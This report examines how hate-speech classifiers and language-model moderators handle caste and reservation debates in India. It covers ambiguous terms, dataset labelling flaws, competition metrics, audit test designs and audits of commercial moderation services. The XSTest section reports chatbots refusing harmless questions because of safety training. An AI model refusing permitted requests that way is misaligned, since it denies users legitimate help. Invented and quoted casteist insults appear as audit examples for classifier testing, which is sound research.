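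"Quota" has another political sense. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) includes a post that calls a politician his party's "quota minister", which appears to mean that he was appointed from the party's share of positions in a coalition. The post then demands that traitors be thrown out of the country. A classifier trained on posts like this could learn to associate "quota" with abuse, even though the quarrel has nothing to do with caste.

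Classifiers that take the whole sentence into account can probably learn to recognise when "quota" refers to train tickets. The task may be harder when the word keeps the same meaning and only the speaker's purpose changes. The invented sentence "Nobody in my family would have become a doctor without the quota" is both a personal account and an argument for the policy. Changing "my" to "your" turns it into a taunt, though neither version contains a swear word or names a group.

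### What people who use reservation report

In 2021, Kain and colleagues interviewed 12 scholars and activists, who described frequent abuse for using reservation. "Quotawala" and "reservation-wala" were among the most common terms in casteist abuse online. People in pilot interviews also mentioned "reservation people" and "quota fellows". These insults are based on the relaxed entry requirements that can come with a reserved place. One interviewee worried that children and teenagers who read such comments would come to feel inferior to their classmates.

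Kain and colleagues describe this as a "double stigma", because people look down on lower castes for their caste and again for using the policy meant to help them. The accusation can also shut down an argument. One interviewee said that upper-caste people who speak up for Dalits are praised as champions of secularism, while SC, ST and OBC people who do the same are told they are casteist or unworthy of reservation. *Memes of Marginalization* found memes that similarly presented Dalits as undeserving of fee concessions and reserved jobs and college places.

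Even the examples in the interview report can be ambiguous. Kain and colleagues reproduce a tweet that they say mocks Dalits for using reservation. In translation, it dismisses a long piece of "propaganda" as meaning only that Dalits equal reservation. Read without the rest of the conversation, the same words could come from a Dalit who is tired of hearing that claim.

The interviews explain how the abuse works but can't show how common it is, because the researchers deliberately chose intellectuals and activists who used social media. For a figure, they cite a 2019 study by Equality Labs, an organisation that campaigns against caste, which found that 40% of the casteist hate speech it encountered on Facebook concerned reservation. That study covered 1,000 hateful posts in six languages, of which 13% were casteist, according to The News Minute's *FB does little to curb hate speech against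 Muslims, Dalits, minorities*. The number of posts behind the 40% is therefore small:

casteist posts about reservation = 1,000 × 0.13 × 0.40 = 52

The figure is the share of casteist posts that concern reservation, not the share of reservation posts that are casteist, which could be far lower. Indians may well write thousands of ordinary posts about reservation for every one like those 52. The study collected only hateful posts, so a classifier trained on them would have no harmless posts about reservation to learn from.

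### What does "15 percent" mean?

Labels can be wrong even when a dataset includes caste. For example, *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* labels as casteist or classist a complaint about the cabinet that uses the Hindi phrase *yahi 15 percent wale* (roughly "these same 15-percent people"). The English translation ties the 15 percent to the Scheduled Castes' quota, but the Hindi could also mean the upper castes.

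Kanshi Ram, who founded the Bahujan Samaj Party to unite Dalits and other lower castes, used the number in the second sense when he explained Indian politics with a ball-pen. *Building a Bahujan front Kanshi Ram and the OBCs* (Jaffrelot, 2013) reports that the top of the pen stood for the upper castes, who made up 15% of the population and ruled the country, and the rest stood for the other 85%. Open's *Reinventing Kanshi Ram* describes "15 per cent" as his shorthand for upper castes. The Caravan's *Kanshi Ram's political vision for Bahujans can still unseat India's ruling class* puts the castes he called Bahujan at almost 85%.

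Ordinary commenters use the number this way too. Another commenter in the same dataset tells an opponent that the "general caste" makes up less than 15% of the population. The facts about the cabinet also favour this reading. India has no quota for ministers, and Scheduled Castes have never held nearly all the senior posts in a central cabinet, whereas upper castes often have.

The choice between the two meanings changes the label:

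| Meaning of "15 percent" | What the comment says | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes, from their quota | People who depend on reservation run the cabinet | Casteist, against Scheduled Castes |
| Upper castes, from their share of the population | A small, powerful minority runs the cabinet | Non-casteist, as a complaint about representation |

The second label is debatable. "These same 15-percent people" is contemptuous, and a rater might call it casteist against the upper castes. However, under the dataset's guidelines, merely mentioning a group isn't bias, and complaints that one group holds too many posts are common in politics.

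The dataset's caste label doesn't record which caste a comment attacks, so a developer can't tell from the label alone which meaning the raters had in mind. The team also couldn't check how well its Hindi raters agreed on this label, because the sample for its second agreement test contained no casteist Hindi comments.

One wrong label would have little effect on a classifier, but if raters made the same mistake repeatedly, the classifier would learn to flag a standard phrase of Bahujan politics, and most of the people it wrongly flagged would be supporters of reservation. Developers could reduce this risk by labelling comments in the original language, recording whom each comment targets, and including raters who know the slogans of both sides.

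### Where could a platform draw the line?

The easiest posts to classify are clearly about either a rule or a group of people. "Quotas should depend on income, not caste" and "Private companies should have quotas too" are about rules. "Quota doctors are too stupid to hold a scalpel" attacks people who use reservation, and "Brahmins are parasites" attacks a group mostly ineligible for it. A platform could allow any claim about what reservation does or should do, however hostile, and flag posts that call people inferior or contemptible because of their caste or because they used a quota.

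The Bombay High Court made a similar distinction in *Criminal Appeal No.566 of 2021* (2024). A man from the Chambhar community, a Scheduled Caste, complained about WhatsApp messages from a woman who he alleged had secretly married him and then left him when she learned his caste. His lawyer argued that by forwarding the messages she had published material that created hatred. Her lawyer replied that they only expressed views against the reservation system, contained no offensive language and went to him alone. The court decided that the messages were opinions about reservation and did not promote hatred of Scheduled Castes, and it upheld the dismissal of the case before trial.

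The judgment doesn't quote the messages, so a developer can't use them as labelled examples. The case also shows that the text of a message may reveal little about the sender's intent. A forwarded argument against quotas is ordinary politics in a family group chat, but it may be meant to hurt when someone sends it to a former partner after a dispute about his caste.

Three months earlier, in *Criminal Appeal No. 2622 of 2024* (2024), the Supreme Court of India considered a YouTube video that made derogatory statements about a man from a Scheduled Caste. It held that insulting such a person is an offence under the Atrocities Act only if the person's caste is the reason for the insult. The separate offence of promoting hatred requires ill feeling towards Scheduled Castes or Tribes as a group, rather than towards one member. The Supreme Court of India (2026) cited the ruling in January 2026.

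The judges decided whether caste was the reason by asking whether the speaker would have made the same allegations if the man had not belonged to a Scheduled Caste. This is much like a swap test, but it tests the speaker's motive instead of a classifier's score. The remark about the quotawala surgeon would probably count as casteist on this test, because it only makes sense if the speaker thinks the surgeon used a quota.

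But a platform can't simply copy the law. The Supreme Court stressed that courts must read criminal statutes strictly, and platforms can remove posts that are legal. Because the Atrocities Act doesn't cover OBCs, a classifier that followed it exactly would flag the quotawala taunt against an SC surgeon but not against an OBC surgeon.

Some anti-caste researchers would define hate speech more broadly. Kain and colleagues use Shanmugavelan's definition of caste-hate speech, which includes communication that degrades people's self-worth or perpetuates discrimination on the basis of caste. They warn that such speech can look like mere opinion or comedy. An opponent of reservation could reply that almost any strong argument against quotas might hurt the people who use them, so a moderator could use this definition to remove one side of a legitimate debate.

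People can also disagree about whether mocking someone for using a quota attacks their identity. The United Nations definition that Das and colleagues used for their Hindi test suite covers pejorative language about people "on the basis of who they are", including their descent. Someone might argue that using a quota is an action, like accepting a scholarship, and is therefore open to criticism. But only members of listed groups are eligible for SC, ST and OBC quotas, so the taunt also identifies the target's background. The EWS quota complicates this, because a poor Brahmin can use it and someone could call him a quotawala too.

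The hardest cases are general claims about competence, such as "Reservation gives us worse doctors." Opponents can defend this as a claim about the effects of lower entry marks, and it is one of their main arguments. Supporters can answer that students admitted with lower marks still must pass their medical exams, and that the claim casts doubt on every Dalit doctor. Supporters make a similar claim when they say "People oppose reservation because they can't bear to see Dalits succeed." This amounts to calling every opponent a bigot, including those who simply want quotas based on income.

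Under the rule suggested here, both claims would stay up as general statements but would count as abuse when someone aimed them at a particular person, as in "You're a bad doctor because you came in through the quota." But Dalit doctors would still see the general claim constantly, and many would experience it as the same insult. A platform that considered this harm more serious than removing an argument could reasonably set a stricter rule, but it would need to apply the same rule to sweeping claims about opponents of reservation.

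### A small test set

Swapping group names can't test most of this, because many posts about reservation don't name a group. For example, replacing "my family" with "your family" turns a personal story into a taunt without changing any identity term. A useful test set therefore has to vary the speaker's position, purpose and meaning.

An auditor could begin with 50 sentences of each of these kinds, 400 in total. All the examples are invented.

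| Kind of sentence | Example | Should it be flagged? | Error it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| For reservation | "Keep the SC quota in medical colleges." | No | False positives for supporters |
| Against reservation | "Scrap the SC quota in medical colleges." | No | False positives for opponents |
| Neutral news | "The court refused to raise the OBC quota to 27%." | No | False positives caused by official terms |
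| Personal account | "I got my seat through the SC quota and now I teach surgery." | No | False positives for people who use reservation |
| Quoted abuse | "A patient called me a quotawala and asked for another doctor." | No | False positives for people who report abuse |
| Coded insult about merit | "What would a quotawala know about surgery?" | Yes | False negatives for abuse of people who use reservation |
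| Abuse of people outside the quotas | "General category people are parasites." | Yes | False negatives for abuse of the other side |
| Travel | "My reservation is still on the waiting list." | No | False positives caused by the wrong sense of a word |

The auditor should report each row separately, because a classifier that flagged nothing would still be right about 300 of the 400 sentences.

Comparing the first two rows directly could be misleading, because "scrap" is a more hostile word than "keep". A classifier might score the second sentence higher for that reason alone. The legal ceiling of 50% on quotas offers a way to check this, since people who want more reservation usually want to scrap the ceiling and those who want less want to keep it. Suppose the classifier gives these scores:

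| | "Keep" | "Scrap" |
|---|---|---|
| The SC quota | 0.18 (for reservation) | 0.34 (against) |
| The 50% ceiling | 0.15 (against) | 0.25 (for reservation) |

The auditor can then separate the effect of the opinion from the effect of the verb:

effect of opposing reservation = (0.34 + 0.15) ÷ 2 − (0.18 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.03

effect of "scrap" = (0.34 + 0.25) ÷ 2 − (0.18 + 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.13

Most of the 0.16 difference in the first row comes from the verb, so someone who read only that row would overestimate the classifier's bias against opponents of reservation.

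Swapping the type of quota in a personal account makes more sense than swapping caste names. In "I got my seat through the SC quota", "SC" can be replaced with "OBC", "EWS", "sports" or "management", the last of which covers places that private colleges fill at their own discretion. All five quotas exist, and all five sentences are harmless. If only the SC and OBC versions score highly, the classifier is probably reacting to the caste categories. If all five do, the word "quota" is a more likely cause.

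The insults about merit should include some that contain no reservation word, such as "I hope your surgeon got in on marks." Otherwise a classifier could pass the test by blocking "quotawala", and it would then fail on the quoted abuse. Raters can recognise such insults if the guidelines include them. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* lists as covert aggression a similar question asking a student how many more years he will take a scholarship "out of our tax". Each insult should also have a harmless counterpart with the same structure. "What would a first-year student know about surgery?" is dismissive but unrelated to caste. A classifier that flags both an insult and its counterpart is probably reacting to the sneering form.

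Supporters and opponents of reservation, from several castes, should write and label the sentences together. The auditor might recruit three people from each side and keep a sentence in the main set only if at least five of the six agree on its label. Claims like "Reservation gives us worse doctors" would probably fail this test and belong in a separate set with no correct answers. The auditor could still check whether the classifier flags one side's disputed claims more often than the other's. A difference wouldn't prove bias, since some people think abuse of Dalits deserves stricter treatment, but a platform should know about it and be able to defend it.

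Fifty sentences of each kind are enough to find large problems. Suppose that in 50 pairs for and against reservation, with the verbs balanced, the classifier flags only the "against" version in nine pairs and only the "for" version in one. If the speaker's position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time:

2 × (1 + 10) ÷ 2¹⁰ = 0.021

The test could miss small problems. If the classifier flagged none of the 50 travel sentences, its true error rate on such sentences could still be almost 6%, which would affect many posts on a platform where people often complain about trains.

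The auditor should also test some replies together with the posts they answer. "Merit always shows" is a compliment under a list of exam results and probably an insult under a Dalit student's graduation photo. If the classifier gives both the same score, the auditor should check whether it receives the earlier post as input. If it doesn't, retraining it on more single posts won't help it tell the two apart.

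## Do classifiers trained on Indian data do better?

Classifiers trained on Indian data can learn insults that Perspective never did, but no published result shows that they treat caste names more fairly. One of the two Hindi models that Das and colleagues tested flagged nearly three-quarters of the neutral statements about groups, even though it was trained on Hindi tweets. Whether local data helps depends on how researchers found the posts, who labelled them and whether the harmless examples include any caste names.

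Few datasets focus on caste. *BhashaSutra* (Kumar, Raj and Saha, 2026) surveys more than 200 datasets for Indian languages, and its discussion of hate speech describes only one as caste-based (Gupta and colleagues, 2025). Others include caste as one target among several.

### Datasets with a caste label

*The ComMA Dataset V0.2* contains about 15,000 comments. The team originally labelled aggression, sexism and religious hostility. They added a caste label after reading Bangla comments about Ranu Mondol, a former beggar who became famous as a singer. Commenters mocked her as poor and low-caste, and the annotators often couldn't tell which a comment was about, so the team put caste and class under one label. One comment compares her success to giving a dog a taste of ghee. It names no caste, so a classifier that relied on caste names would miss it.

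The Tamil data comes from two research competitions, in which teams train classifiers on the same comments and the organisers rank them on a hidden test set. *Overview of Shared Task on Caste and Migration Hate Speech Detection* (Rajiakodi, Chakravarthi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which had 7,875 YouTube comments, 3,005 of them hateful. *Findings of the Shared Task on Caste and Migration Hate Speech Detection* (Rajiakodi, Chakravarthi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second. A single label covers hatred of castes and of migrants, such as North Indians who move to Tamil Nadu for work. A classifier could therefore score well mainly by recognising abuse of migrants, and the published results don't separate the two kinds of hatred.

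*HateDay* is a test set of tweets from a single day, with a sample from India. The table compares the three:

| | ComMA | Tamil competitions | HateDay, India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 15,000 comments | 7,875 comments | 20,000 tweets |
| Language | Hindi, Bangla, Meitei, Indian English | Tamil, some mixed with English | Mostly English |
| Source | YouTube, Facebook, Twitter, Telegram | YouTube | Twitter |
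| How researchers found the posts | Searches for controversial topics and hashtags | Searches for videos about caste and migration | Random sample |
| What the label covers | Discrimination by caste or class | Abuse, mockery or delegitimisation of a caste or migrant group | Attacks on people for a group characteristic, with the target recorded |
| Harmless posts that name a caste | A published example, but no count | No published example or count | No count |

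The ComMA team did not publish how many comments had the caste label, and they trained their first classifiers only on aggression, gender and religion. Their classifier for religious hostility in Bangla had a micro-F1 of 0.88, which for a yes-or-no label is the share of comments it classified correctly. But 861 of the 967 Bangla test comments were not hostile to a religion, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored 0.89.

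### What a macro-F1 of 0.88 means

The Tamil competitions use macro-F1, which makes it harder for a classifier to score well by flagging nothing. *Detecting caste and migration hate speech in low-resource Tamil language* (Chakravarthi, Rajiakodi and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.73 for its best baseline classifier. The winning score was 0.82 in 2024 and 0.88 in 2025.

The 2025 winners were Ruman, Chowdhury and Murad (2025), in *CUET_N317@LT-EDI 2025*. They fine-tuned a Tamil language model and published its results on the 1,576 test comments:

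| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 522 | 84 |
| Harmless comments | 94 | 876 |

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful comments that the classifier flags:

precision = 522 ÷ (522 + 94) = 0.847

recall = 522 ÷ (522 + 84) = 0.861

F1 for hateful comments = 2 × 0.847 × 0.861 ÷ (0.847 + 0.861) = 0.854

The same calculation for harmless comments gives 0.908, and macro-F1 is the average of the two:

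macro-F1 = (0.854 + 0.908) ÷ 2 = 0.881

The last-placed team in 2024 scored a macro-F1 of 0.38. A program that never flagged anything would get the same macro-F1, with an F1 of 0 for hateful comments.

The winning classifier wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless comments and missed 13.9% of the hateful ones. Neither figure reveals how it treats harmless comments that name a caste, which could be much worse. Suppose the same number of test comments were divided like this (the figures are invented):

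| | Name a caste or migrant group | Name no group |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 550 | 56 |
| Harmless comments | 60 | 910 |

A blocklist that flagged every comment naming a group would have had a macro-F1 of 0.92 and won the competition. It would also have flagged all 60 harmless comments that name a group, including any from people stating their own caste. If 400 of the harmless comments had named a group instead of 60, the same blocklist would have scored 0.71. Unless many of the harmless comments contain caste names, a high macro-F1 is not good evidence that a classifier does more than look for group names.

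Classifiers seem to be able to label much of the Tamil data from individual words. One team in 2025 scored 0.78 by counting words and pairs of words, with almost no information about sentence structure. Ruman and colleagues also got 0.78 with two large multilingual language models that can use the whole sentence. The useful words may be swear words rather than caste names, which can't be determined from the published scores. Running the blocklist on the data could show which they are.

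The 0.88 may also be inflated. The winners started from a model already trained on caste hate speech and named after LT-EDI, the workshop that hosts the competitions. The 2024 and 2025 datasets have exactly the same numbers of hateful and harmless comments, split differently between training and test sets, so the organisers probably reshuffled the same comments. If the starting model was trained on the 2024 training set, which held 68% of them, its training data would have included about 1,070 of the 1,576 test comments, along with their labels.

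That would explain why the winners' other individual language models scored only 0.78 or 0.79, including the plain Tamil model that the borrowed one was made from. But neither team of researchers reports an overlap, and the second-placed team scored 0.86 with a Tamil model and, according to the organisers, no outside data. Testing the winning classifier on newly collected comments would show how much of its lead remains.

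### Do the harmless comments name castes?

Searching for caste names risks biasing a dataset when researchers search where people are already arguing. A random sample of all results for "Dalit" would include exam results and wedding announcements along with the abuse. Rajiakodi and colleagues searched for videos with terms such as "devar" and "Agamudiyar", both caste names, and "Melpathi temple issue", a dispute over whether Dalits could enter a village temple. Comments under such videos probably include many harmless mentions of caste, but few of the kind people make when nobody is arguing.

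Cleaning the data may have removed some of the most useful examples. The organisers deleted comments of fewer than three words, as did the ComMA team. In Tamil, "I am a Paraiyar" is only two words, *naan Paraiyan*. A classifier trained on the remaining comments would have fewer short, plain self-descriptions to learn from. Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier misclassified sentences of this kind when they contained the word "gay".

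In 2024, the organisers defined a harmless comment as one with no text aimed at any caste or migrant group. An annotator could read this as excluding any comment addressed to a caste, even a friendly one. The 2025 definition is better because it excludes only discriminatory or derogatory remarks. But if the comments are the same in both years, the labels may also be unchanged, with only the definition reworded.

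The hate speech examples that Rajiakodi and colleagues published in 2024 show how hard these labels are to learn from. In one, the writer tells a Pallar, a member of a Scheduled Caste, that he is not Tamil and asks how he could become a Vellalar, a member of a traditionally higher-ranked landowning caste. This is plainly casteist, but it contains no swear word, and the insult depends entirely on the two caste names.

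Another example, in translation, is "Why do you want to separate the Mukkulathor?" Mukkulathor is a joint name for three related castes. The sentence itself insults nobody, though the writer may be angry with someone and earlier comments may have made the question hostile. A classifier given only this text and the label "hate speech" has little to learn from except the caste name.

In a third example, the writer demands that North Indians be banished, so the organisers labelled the comment as hatred of migrants. He also identifies himself as a Dalit with the Tamil phrase *na Parayan thanda*, roughly "I'm a Paraiyar, man", which the English translation leaves in Tamil. The label is correct, but training on the comment would still teach a classifier to associate "Parayan" with hate.

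Three examples can't show how common such comments are among the 3,005 hateful ones. A useful count would sort every comment in the dataset by whether it is hateful and whether it names a caste, as in the invented table. It should also list each caste separately, because if "Parayan" appears mostly in hateful comments and "Vellalar" mostly in harmless ones, the classifier could learn to treat the two groups differently even if the totals look balanced.

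ComMA's rule that merely mentioning a group isn't bias is clearer, and its harmless comment about Brahmins and Namashudras follows it. But a good labelling rule can't correct an unbalanced collection. The team's most common words include no caste names, but they do include religious ones:

| Word | Occurrences | Share in aggressive, sexist or religiously hostile comments |
|---|---|---|
| muslims | 184 | 83% |
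| muslim | 338 | 53% |
| people | 193 | 48% |
| hindu | 169 | 44% |

"Hindu" was slightly less likely than "people" to appear in a hostile comment, while "muslims" was much more likely to. "Muslims" probably differs from "muslim" because people use the plural for sweeping claims about the group. A simple classifier trained on this data would learn that "muslims" is strong evidence of abuse and "hindu" is not. This pattern arises partly because the team looked for comments on videos and channels that attracted hatred of women and religious minorities, especially Muslims.

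### An ordinary day on Twitter

*HateDay* avoided this problem by sampling at random from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. It used 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, 240,000 in total. The Indian sample came from users whose profiles gave a location in India. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and named the target of any hateful tweet.

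The researchers report that 1.7% of the Indian tweets were hateful, compared with an average of 0.7% across all twelve samples. (Their count of 430 hateful tweets for India would be 2.2%.) Religion was the target in 41% of the hateful Indian tweets, and most of these targeted Muslims. Casteism appeared only in the Indian sample, and it was so rare that the researchers grouped it with age, occupation, disability and social class under "other".

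Harmful posts are so rare on an ordinary day that a classifier can do well in a competition and still be wrong about most of what it flags. In the Tamil data, 38% of the comments are hateful. Suppose the winning classifier had the same error rates on 10,000 posts of which 1.7%, or 170, were hateful:

hateful posts flagged = 170 × 0.861 = 146

harmless posts flagged = 9,830 × 0.097 = 953

precision = 146 ÷ (146 + 953) = 13%

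About seven out of eight flagged posts would be harmless, and the macro-F1 would fall from 0.88 to 0.59 although the classifier had not changed. In practice, it would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary posts, since most don't concern caste or migration. Most of the harmless posts it did flag might then be ones that mention a caste.

The researchers compared systems by average precision. To calculate it, they rank the tweets by score and work down the list, recording the precision each time they reach a hateful one. A perfect ranking scores 100%. They tested each system on five existing Indian datasets combined and on the tweets from that day:

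| System | Existing Indian datasets | Indian tweets from one day |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Best open classifier for India | 54.3% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 50.9% | 13.4% |
| Aya 23 (8 billion parameters) | 52.7% | 10.4% |

The open classifier was less than 8 points behind Perspective on the existing datasets but 35 points behind on the random tweets, where it also did worse than two small language models that had no special training for the task.

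Average precision depends on how common hateful posts are, which accounts for some of the drop from one column to the other. A random ranking would score about 2% on the Indian tweets, but about 40% on a dataset in which 40% of the posts were hateful. The open classifier's 7.8% is better than chance, and its 54.3% may be less impressive than it looks. How common hateful posts are can't explain why Perspective scored so much higher on the same tweets.

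The comparison also put the open classifiers at a disadvantage. All five that the researchers tested for India are versions of MuRIL, a language model for Indian languages, each fine-tuned to detect abuse in one language (Kannada, Marathi, Bengali, Tamil or English). Most were therefore tested outside their main language. They were also trained to detect abuse in general, while the test counted flagging a tweet as a mistake if the tweet was offensive but not hateful. Perspective had an advantage here because the researchers used its score for attacks on identity rather than its general toxicity score.

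Training on local data worked much better in Nigeria. A classifier built for Nigerian Twitter had an average precision of 30.9% on Nigerian tweets, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. The Nigerian classifier's developers used a definition of hate speech close to the test's, which must have helped, and the sample contained few hateful tweets. Still, the result suggests that the weak performance in India has more to do with the particular classifiers than with local training.

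The researchers found that the amount of labelled data for a language or country did not correlate significantly with performance. Performance did correlate with how closely the targets in existing datasets matched the targets of real hatred (a correlation of 0.76). They suggest that performance was relatively good in India because its datasets concentrate on religion, as does much of its online hatred. But the correlation covers only twelve samples, and the best system in India was Perspective, whose training data differs from those datasets. India's higher rate of hateful tweets would also have raised its average precision.

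These results don't show that Perspective detects casteism well. Most of its 42.9% could come from recognising hatred of Muslims, which it also handled better than hatred of Dalits in the Hindi tests. The study gives no separate result for caste, and its sample is too small for a reliable one. If 5% of hateful tweets were casteist (an invented figure), researchers would have to label about 118,000 random tweets to find 100 casteist ones. A practical compromise would be to train on posts found by searching and test on two random samples, one of all posts and one of posts that name a caste.

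The researchers estimate that even with the best system for each country or language, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. They also found that many of the neutral tweets with the highest scores mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. Mistaking such mentions for hate speech also affects Dalits who report abuse.

### Which Indians should label the posts?

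Rajiakodi and colleagues deliberately recruited annotators from both dominant and historically marginalised castes. Three people labelled each Tamil comment independently, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. This high agreement suggests that people from different castes can apply the same definition to most comments.

The average leaves room for a serious disagreement, though. Alpha compares how often annotators disagreed with how often they would disagree by chance. With 38% of comments labelled hateful, the number of disputed comments can be estimated:

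disagreement expected by chance = 2 × 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.47

actual disagreement between two annotators = (1 − 0.834) × 0.47 = 0.078

With three annotators and two labels, any comment that isn't unanimous splits two to one, and two of its three possible pairs disagree:

comments with a split vote = 0.078 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.117, or about 920 of the 7,875

The organisers don't say whether those splits followed caste lines. If the splits came from random mistakes, a majority vote would correct most of them. If Dalit annotators were usually the ones outvoted, the vote would remove their judgement from the comments where it was most needed. Publishing the individual labels, with only a broad caste category for each annotator, would let researchers check this without naming anyone.

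In the ComMA team's test on 208 Bangla comments, three annotators agreed less about caste and class than about any other category they could test. Their alpha was 0.49 for the caste and class label and at least 0.66 for the others. Casteist comments may have been rare in the sample, so a few disagreements could have lowered the figure a lot. But the annotators may also have struggled to distinguish contempt for someone's caste from contempt for their poverty, which the team had already found difficult.

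ComMA's documentation describes its annotators in unusual detail, listing their age, religion, education and, for most of them, political leaning, but not their caste. The annotators listed for the Hindi and English comments were all Hindu men. They judged hostility towards Muslims and women, as well as casteism, and high agreement among them could partly reflect what they had in common. The three Indian annotators for *HateDay* were all under 30, and the study doesn't give their castes either.

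When choosing annotators by community, including one Dalit in every group of three is not enough. A Dalit from Tamil Nadu may never have heard the Rajasthani onion taunt, and a Paraiyar and a Pallar may disagree about an insult that concerns only one of them. When a comment names a specific jati, at least one annotator should know how people in the comment's region use the name. If the other annotators outvote that person, a developer should review the comment again.

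## Do language-model moderators and guard models remove the problem?

Language models can read a written policy and the conversation around a post, which should help them tell a family story from an insult. But in tests, moderation systems built on them still flag harmless mentions of some groups, and the main audits don't cover caste.

### How a language model applies a policy

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. To use one as a moderator, a platform gives it written instructions, such as "Flag posts that insult people for their caste or for using a quota. Don't flag arguments about whether quotas should exist." The platform then adds the post and asks for a one-word answer, "safe" or "unsafe".

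An operator can also turn this answer into a score. Before the model produces a word, it gives every possible word a number, and likelier words get higher numbers. Suppose that after reading the post about the Chamar grandmother, it gives "unsafe" 1.2 and "safe" 2.0 (invented numbers):

score = e^1.2 ÷ (e^1.2 + e^2.0) = 0.31

At a threshold of 0.5, the post stays up. Some companies don't reveal these numbers to customers, so an auditor can count errors but can't calculate measures that need a score, such as the BPSN AUC.

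A guard model is a language model that developers have trained further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. It is usually small, so checking every message takes little compute. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Indian languages, built from a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The model receives each conversation along with a numbered list of 23 kinds of harm. It labels the user's message and the chatbot's reply separately as safe or unsafe, and identifies which kinds of harm they contain.

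| | Older classifier | Language model with a policy | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules come from | Labelled posts | Written instructions | Labelled examples and a list of harms |
| Typical output | A score | A label, often with an explanation | A label and a kind of harm |
| How to change a rule | Relabel posts and retrain | Rewrite the instructions | Edit the list, and probably retrain |

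Developers designed most guard models to check conversations with chatbots. A platform that uses one on social media posts is therefore applying somebody else's rules, which may not mention caste.

### What context can and can't fix

An older classifier needs many labelled examples to learn that changing "my family" to "your family" can turn a post about quotas into a taunt. A large language model was probably trained on news reports and arguments about reservation, so it may recognise what "quotawala" implies without labelled examples. The operator can also include the post being replied to in the model's input, which would help with a remark like "Merit always shows".

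However, a model can know what a sentence means and still react to a single word in it. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, asked chatbots 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. They also asked 200 similar questions that most chatbots should refuse. The table shows how often each model refused outright:

| Model | Harmless questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
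|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with its original safety instructions | 38.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, without them | 14.0% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, without safety instructions | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety instructions | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

The researchers attribute the refusals to safety training in which words such as "kill" appeared mostly in unsafe examples. Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier misjudged "gay" for much the same reason. Size alone didn't prevent the problem, since this version of Llama 2 was ten times as large as the Mistral model but refused far more harmless questions.

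Written safety instructions helped both models handle unsafe questions but also made them refuse more harmless ones. The instructions also worked unevenly across groups. With them, Mistral refused to justify discrimination against Romani and non-binary people but readily justified it against disabled and trans people. A platform that tells a model to "protect vulnerable groups" can't assume the model will apply the rule to Dalits.

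These are old models, and newer ones do much better on the same questions. According to AIMS's *XSTest*, Stanford's database of AI tests now lists the suite as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the leading models well. But subtler versions of the problem remain, such as MiniMax's errors on posts that quote hate speech to challenge it.

Models can also retain associations from their original training text. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) reports moderate stereotyping by six open models in English and five Indian languages or language mixtures, averaged over caste, religion and four other categories. The scoring method replaced every negative result with zero, so even a model with no overall preference would have scored above zero.

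Fine-tuning can add new associations. HateXplain, a public hate speech dataset, contains 4,140 sentences that include "Muslim", "Muslims", "Islam" or "Arabic" and were suitable for a swap test. Raters labelled 97% of them toxic, far more than the 60% in the invented "Dalit" example. A developer who fine-tuned a guard model on HateXplain would train it on very few harmless sentences about Muslims.

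### Five commercial services

The HateXplain count comes from *Lost in Moderation*, the audit of commercial moderation services. Between March and August 2024, the audit sent about five million English-language queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. Google had built its service on PaLM 2, a large language model, while Perspective used smaller BERT-family models.

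The researchers used four existing datasets, and the table shows the results for two of them. Civil Comments contains long comments by real people. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written sentences, and much of its hate is implied without slurs.

| Service | Harmless Civil Comments flagged | Hateful Civil Comments missed | Harmless ToxiGen sentences flagged | Hateful ToxiGen sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
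| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The 33.2% figure for OpenAI is probably a mistake. The service's accuracy on ToxiGen was 70.3%, and half the sentences were hateful, so it must have missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

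Perspective's 75.4% is a bad sign for caste abuse, because the remark about the quotawala surgeon also insults without using a slur. A lower threshold would have helped. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it usually ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones but scored most of the hateful ones too low to be flagged. Google's AUC on Civil Comments was only 0.67, so changing its threshold would mostly have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

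The differences between groups were large. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 sentences about Jewish people in the ToxiGen sample. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200. The audit reports false positive rates of up to 99% for sentences about Jewish and disabled people.

Some of these flags may come from how the researchers used the service. Google's service returns separate scores for 16 categories, including "Religion & belief" and "Health" as well as "Toxic" and "Insult". The researchers chose the categories that best fitted each dataset and took the highest score among them. If they included "Religion & belief", a harmless sentence about Judaism would have counted as an error even though Google had correctly identified its topic. Including "Health" could have had the same effect on sentences about disability. A platform that combined the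 scores this way would still remove the posts, so Indian operators should check which categories they use before moderating posts about Hindus or Muslims.

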